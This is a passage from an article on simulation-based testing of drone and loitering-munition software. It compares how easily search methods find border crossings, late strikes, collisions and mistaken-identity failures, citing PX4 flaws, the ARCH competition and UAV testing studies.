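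A distance search can miss flaws like the one involving the new zone. If the tester fixes the zones before take-off and varies only wind and position error, the flaw never appears, however many flights the program runs. The tester has to include "a zone appears in mid-flight" among the disturbances. The distance score should then lead the search straight to the flaw, because the drone flies into the new zone as if it didn't exist.

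Some other flaws cannot be found by measuring a drone's distance to a fence. One PX4 flaw appears when an operator changes the drone's home altitude during a flight. Part of the software uses the new value and part keeps using the old one, so the drone never detects that it has reached its waypoint and circles there indefinitely, possibly kilometres from any fence. Liang and colleagues gave four language models the relevant extract of the code, and the strongest, GPT-5.4, identified the flaw in all three attempts. When the models received the full source files instead, none found it.

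Timing faults pose a similar problem. Liang and colleagues also describe a flaw that occasionally makes PX4 ignore a command to pause its mission because two parts of the software fail to synchronize. The ignored command produces no near misses to guide a testing program to the fault. On a loitering munition, the same fault could make the weapon ignore a withdrawal of permission.

Chambers and colleagues measured how abruptly such failures can appear. During take-off, the pilot switched the simulated drone to a mode in which it holds its position. The switch failed in all 20 runs when it came within the first second, in 65% of runs between one and five seconds, and in none after that. The mode the autopilot was in at that moment caused the failures. A search therefore has to hit the right moment, and the score does not indicate when it is getting close.

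A geofence can also cause problems when it works. In one scenario in *HIFuzz* (2023), a study of drones under human control, a drone hit a geofence for which nobody had set a response. It switched to a manual mode, climbed rapidly and flew north. A rule that only checks for crossings would not detect the loss of control that followed.

The count of flaws shows that geofence failures are common enough for several independent teams to run into them, but not whether they took fewer simulations to find than the other failures.

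### Rules that hold because nothing happened

The border formula applies at every moment of the flight, so every flight has a useful score, but a strike formula applies only when the munition commits to a strike. Suppose 3 flights in 100 contain a strike. If software scores the missing event as a very large number, the other 97 flights all get the same top score, which doesn't distinguish a munition that nearly attacked from one that never saw a target. Random simulation also requires many flights. If 1 strike in 32,000 lands across the border, only about 1 flight in a million contains such a strike.

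Many drone rules have this conditional form. *SAFLITE* (2024), which uses a language model to pick promising tests, lists one for parachutes: the drone may deploy its parachute only if the motors are armed, the drone isn't climbing or in certain acrobatic modes, and it is high enough. Any flight that never deploys the parachute satisfies the rule. Chambers and colleagues make the same point about geofences: a test of how a drone responds to a fence is valid only if the flight path crosses the fence or comes near it. Their decision tree discards tests that never reach the condition they were meant to check.

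The competition's gearbox rule with an "if" has a milder form of the problem. If the engine peaks at 4,200 rpm, the condition "engine stays below 3,000" is false and the rule holds by 1,200, whatever the car's speed. But because the condition is numeric, the program can bring the engine speed down first and then raise the car's speed. ForeSee avoids mixing the two units by working on one part of the formula at a time. The benefit is not obvious in the results. ForeSee needed 108 runs in both versions of the contest, while random sampling needed 157 in one and 74 in the other.

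A tester can also guide the search for violations of a strike rule by measuring how close each flight came to a strike. Suppose the munition commits to a strike when its target recognition software is at least 80% confident. A flight on which confidence peaked at 62% was 18 percentage points short. The program first searches for flights that reach 80%, then searches among those with strikes for one where the strike lands across the border. This requires access to the weapon's internal confidence value, which the manufacturer may not want to provide.

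### Searches that stop in the wrong place

Even a score that changes smoothly can mislead a program. Suppose a munition flies up a valley, 400 m from a foreign border to the west and 600 m from another to the east. Each metre per second of crosswind pushes it 45 m sideways. The test allows winds of up to 8 m/s from the east and 15 m/s from the west.

In calm air the score is +400 m. Wind from the east pushes the munition toward the nearer border, lowering the score to +40 m at the 8 m/s limit. A light wind from the west raises the score, because the munition moves toward the middle of the valley. A program that accepts only lower scores will therefore follow the east wind and stop at +40 m. It never tests a 15 m/s west wind, which would push the munition 675 m and put it 75 m across the eastern border.

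Concave borders and long no-strike lists create many such traps, since the score reflects only the nearest edge or site. Abou-Mrad and colleagues call the robustness function "notoriously difficult to optimize". They therefore divide all the ways of breaking a formula into separate boxes and score each flight against every box. This reduced the average number of runs from 28 to 17 on the plain gap rule, but made almost no difference on a more complicated rule with 85 boxes.

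The order of the search mattered more. The program took about 46 runs on average when it worked through the 85 boxes one at a time in random order, compared with 19 when it could choose among them after every run. Two of the boxes never produced a violation. For the munition in the valley, each side of the valley is the equivalent of a box. Two searches, one for each border, would find the crossing that a single search misses.

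### A crossing found quickly may still be rare

In the example with wind and position error, the search needed four runs to find a crossing that occurs once in 32,000 flights. A force that launched 500 of these munitions a year would expect about one crossing every 64 years. The search would have been almost as quick if the odds had been one in a billion.

Adaptive stress testing corrects for this by ranking the crossings by likelihood. Several combinations of disturbance push the munition the full 400 m:

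| Wind | Position error | Distance pushed | Likelihood relative to the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 standard deviations | 3.2 standard deviations | 400 m | 1 |
| 3 standard deviations | 3 standard deviations | 420 m | about 1/3 |
| none | 5 standard deviations | 400 m | about 1/90 |

The top row shows the most likely way to reach the border, so the engineers should work on position error first. If the most likely crossing needs 9 standard deviations, the tester can report that ordinary weather and sensor noise will practically never cause one, though this doesn't cover deliberate spoofing.

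### Easiest to confirm

Before a reported violation counts, a second check of the same data has to confirm it. The ARCH organizers rerun every submitted input through an independent checker, which sometimes disagrees with the submitted result even when the rules are simple and numerical. In one case, throttle inputs had to stay below 61.2 degrees. They did, but by so little that the exported file rounded them to exactly 61.2, and the checker rejected them. Other rejections involved a tool that converts signals into separate readings and so misses what happens between them. Both problems would affect a munition that flies within a metre of a border.

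Next, the failure has to occur on a real vehicle. Chambers and colleagues tried to reproduce six simulated failures on physical drones. Four recurred, and the two that did not both involved the geofence. Six cases are far too few to conclude that simulated geofence failures are less reliable than others, but the result doesn't support the idea that they are easier to confirm.

One practical advantage of boundary tests is that failures found in simulation are easier to confirm on a range. A border is a list of coordinates, so a tester can draw an imaginary one across an empty range, feed the munition the position error that the search found, and watch whether it crosses. The tester can't reproduce the simulated wind on demand, but can wait for a windy day or move the border closer. Confirming that a munition mistakes a farmer for a fighter is much harder, because the test would need realistic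 stand-ins for farmers.

### Easiest to recognize as serious

Because the score ignores harm, it can rank a search's findings in the wrong order. Suppose a search returns three flights. The first strays 200 m past the north edge of the operating area, over empty desert. The second strikes 5 m inside the neighbouring country. The third destroys a bus 4 km inside the operating area. Their scores are −200 m, −5 m and +4,000 m, but a commander would want to hear about them in roughly the reverse order.

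Almost any strike across a border is serious, but the seriousness of other boundary violations depends on the circumstances. A drone that crosses a corner of a keep-out zone may have broken a safety rule or only inconvenienced air traffic planners.

Searching for boundary violations can also make a testing program look more complete than it is, a problem that no score reflects. The missiles that destroyed the school in Minab hit the site that planners had selected, so a tester who had spent a year perfecting boundary searches would have had nothing to report about that strike.

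### Collisions, misses and mistaken identity

A distance can also guide the search for failures other than boundary violations. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) describes the UAV Testing Competition, in which entrants place obstacles in a drone's path to make its avoidance software fail. Each test is scored by the smallest clearance between the drone and the obstacles, which is effectively a signed distance. Miss distance, the gap between the aimpoint and the impact, can guide a search in the same way.

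A test generator can do well without guidance. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) describes the overall winner of the 2025 contests, a generator that produces obstacle layouts largely at random. It first tests each layout in a simplified simulator that runs about ten times as fast as the full one, and passes on only the layouts that seem to cause a violation. The same method should work well for borders, because a border rule depends only on the flight path, which a simple program can predict reasonably well.

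It would not work for mistaken identity, where the outcome depends on what the weapon's camera sees.

| Failure | Number for the search to follow | When the rule holds trivially | What the simulator has to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies across a border | Distance to the border | Never | The flight path |
| Strikes across a border | Distance from the impact to the border | No strike | The path and the decision to strike |
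| Strikes after the window closes | Seconds past expiry | No strike | The decision, the clocks and the messages |
| Hits another aircraft | Clearance | No aircraft nearby | Both flight paths |
| Lands far from its aimpoint | Miss distance | No strike | The path and the dive |
| Attacks a civilian as a fighter | The software's confidence, if the maker reveals it | No strike | What the camera sees and how people behave |
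| Causes excessive civilian harm | None that lawyers agree on | No strike | Who is present, and what the commander knew |

Rules about blast and fragments behave much like the rule on strikes across a border, except that the score is noisy when the fragment model uses random sampling.

A search for mistaken identity can therefore use the software's confidence that a person is a fighter as its guide. The program could change the light, the angle of view and the object in a farmer's hands, and track that confidence as it rises from, say, 30% to 80%. But the images are simulated, so if the software attacks a computer-generated farmer, it may be reacting to the way the simulator draws his clothes. For a rule against excessive harm, the tester has to decide in advance whether the harm in each scenario is excessive, so the search can show only whether the weapon's decisions match the tester's judgments.

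In the table, violations of the border-crossing rule are easier to find, but collisions share much of this advantage because they also depend only on flight paths. When a boundary rule can fail only if the munition attacks something, its violations are as hard to find as other strike failures.

### The comparison nobody has published

No published study seems to have compared how easily the same search finds different kinds of engagement failure in the same simulated weapon. The evidence for and against the claim that boundary violations are easiest to find comes from experiments with gearboxes, camera drones and obstacle courses, each with its own limits and search budget.

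Such a study would have to control for the margin, or it would repeat the comparison between the two gearbox rules, in which the same formula was either trivial or nearly impossible to break. One way is to plant faults in the weapon's software and adjust each one until random simulation triggers it equally often, say once in 1,000 flights. The faults would cause failures such as a border crossing, a late strike, a collision, a strike too near a listed site and a mistaken identity. If a search then found the border fault in 20 runs and the identity fault in 600, the difference would come from the type of failure.

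Besides the number of runs, the study would need to record the hours experts spend writing each rule, the share of trials in which the search succeeds, the share of its findings that recur on a test range, and how serious commanders judge each finding to be when they don't know its score. It would also need more than the ten trials that ARCH uses. If a search succeeds in nine of ten trials for one kind of failure and five of ten for another, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time.
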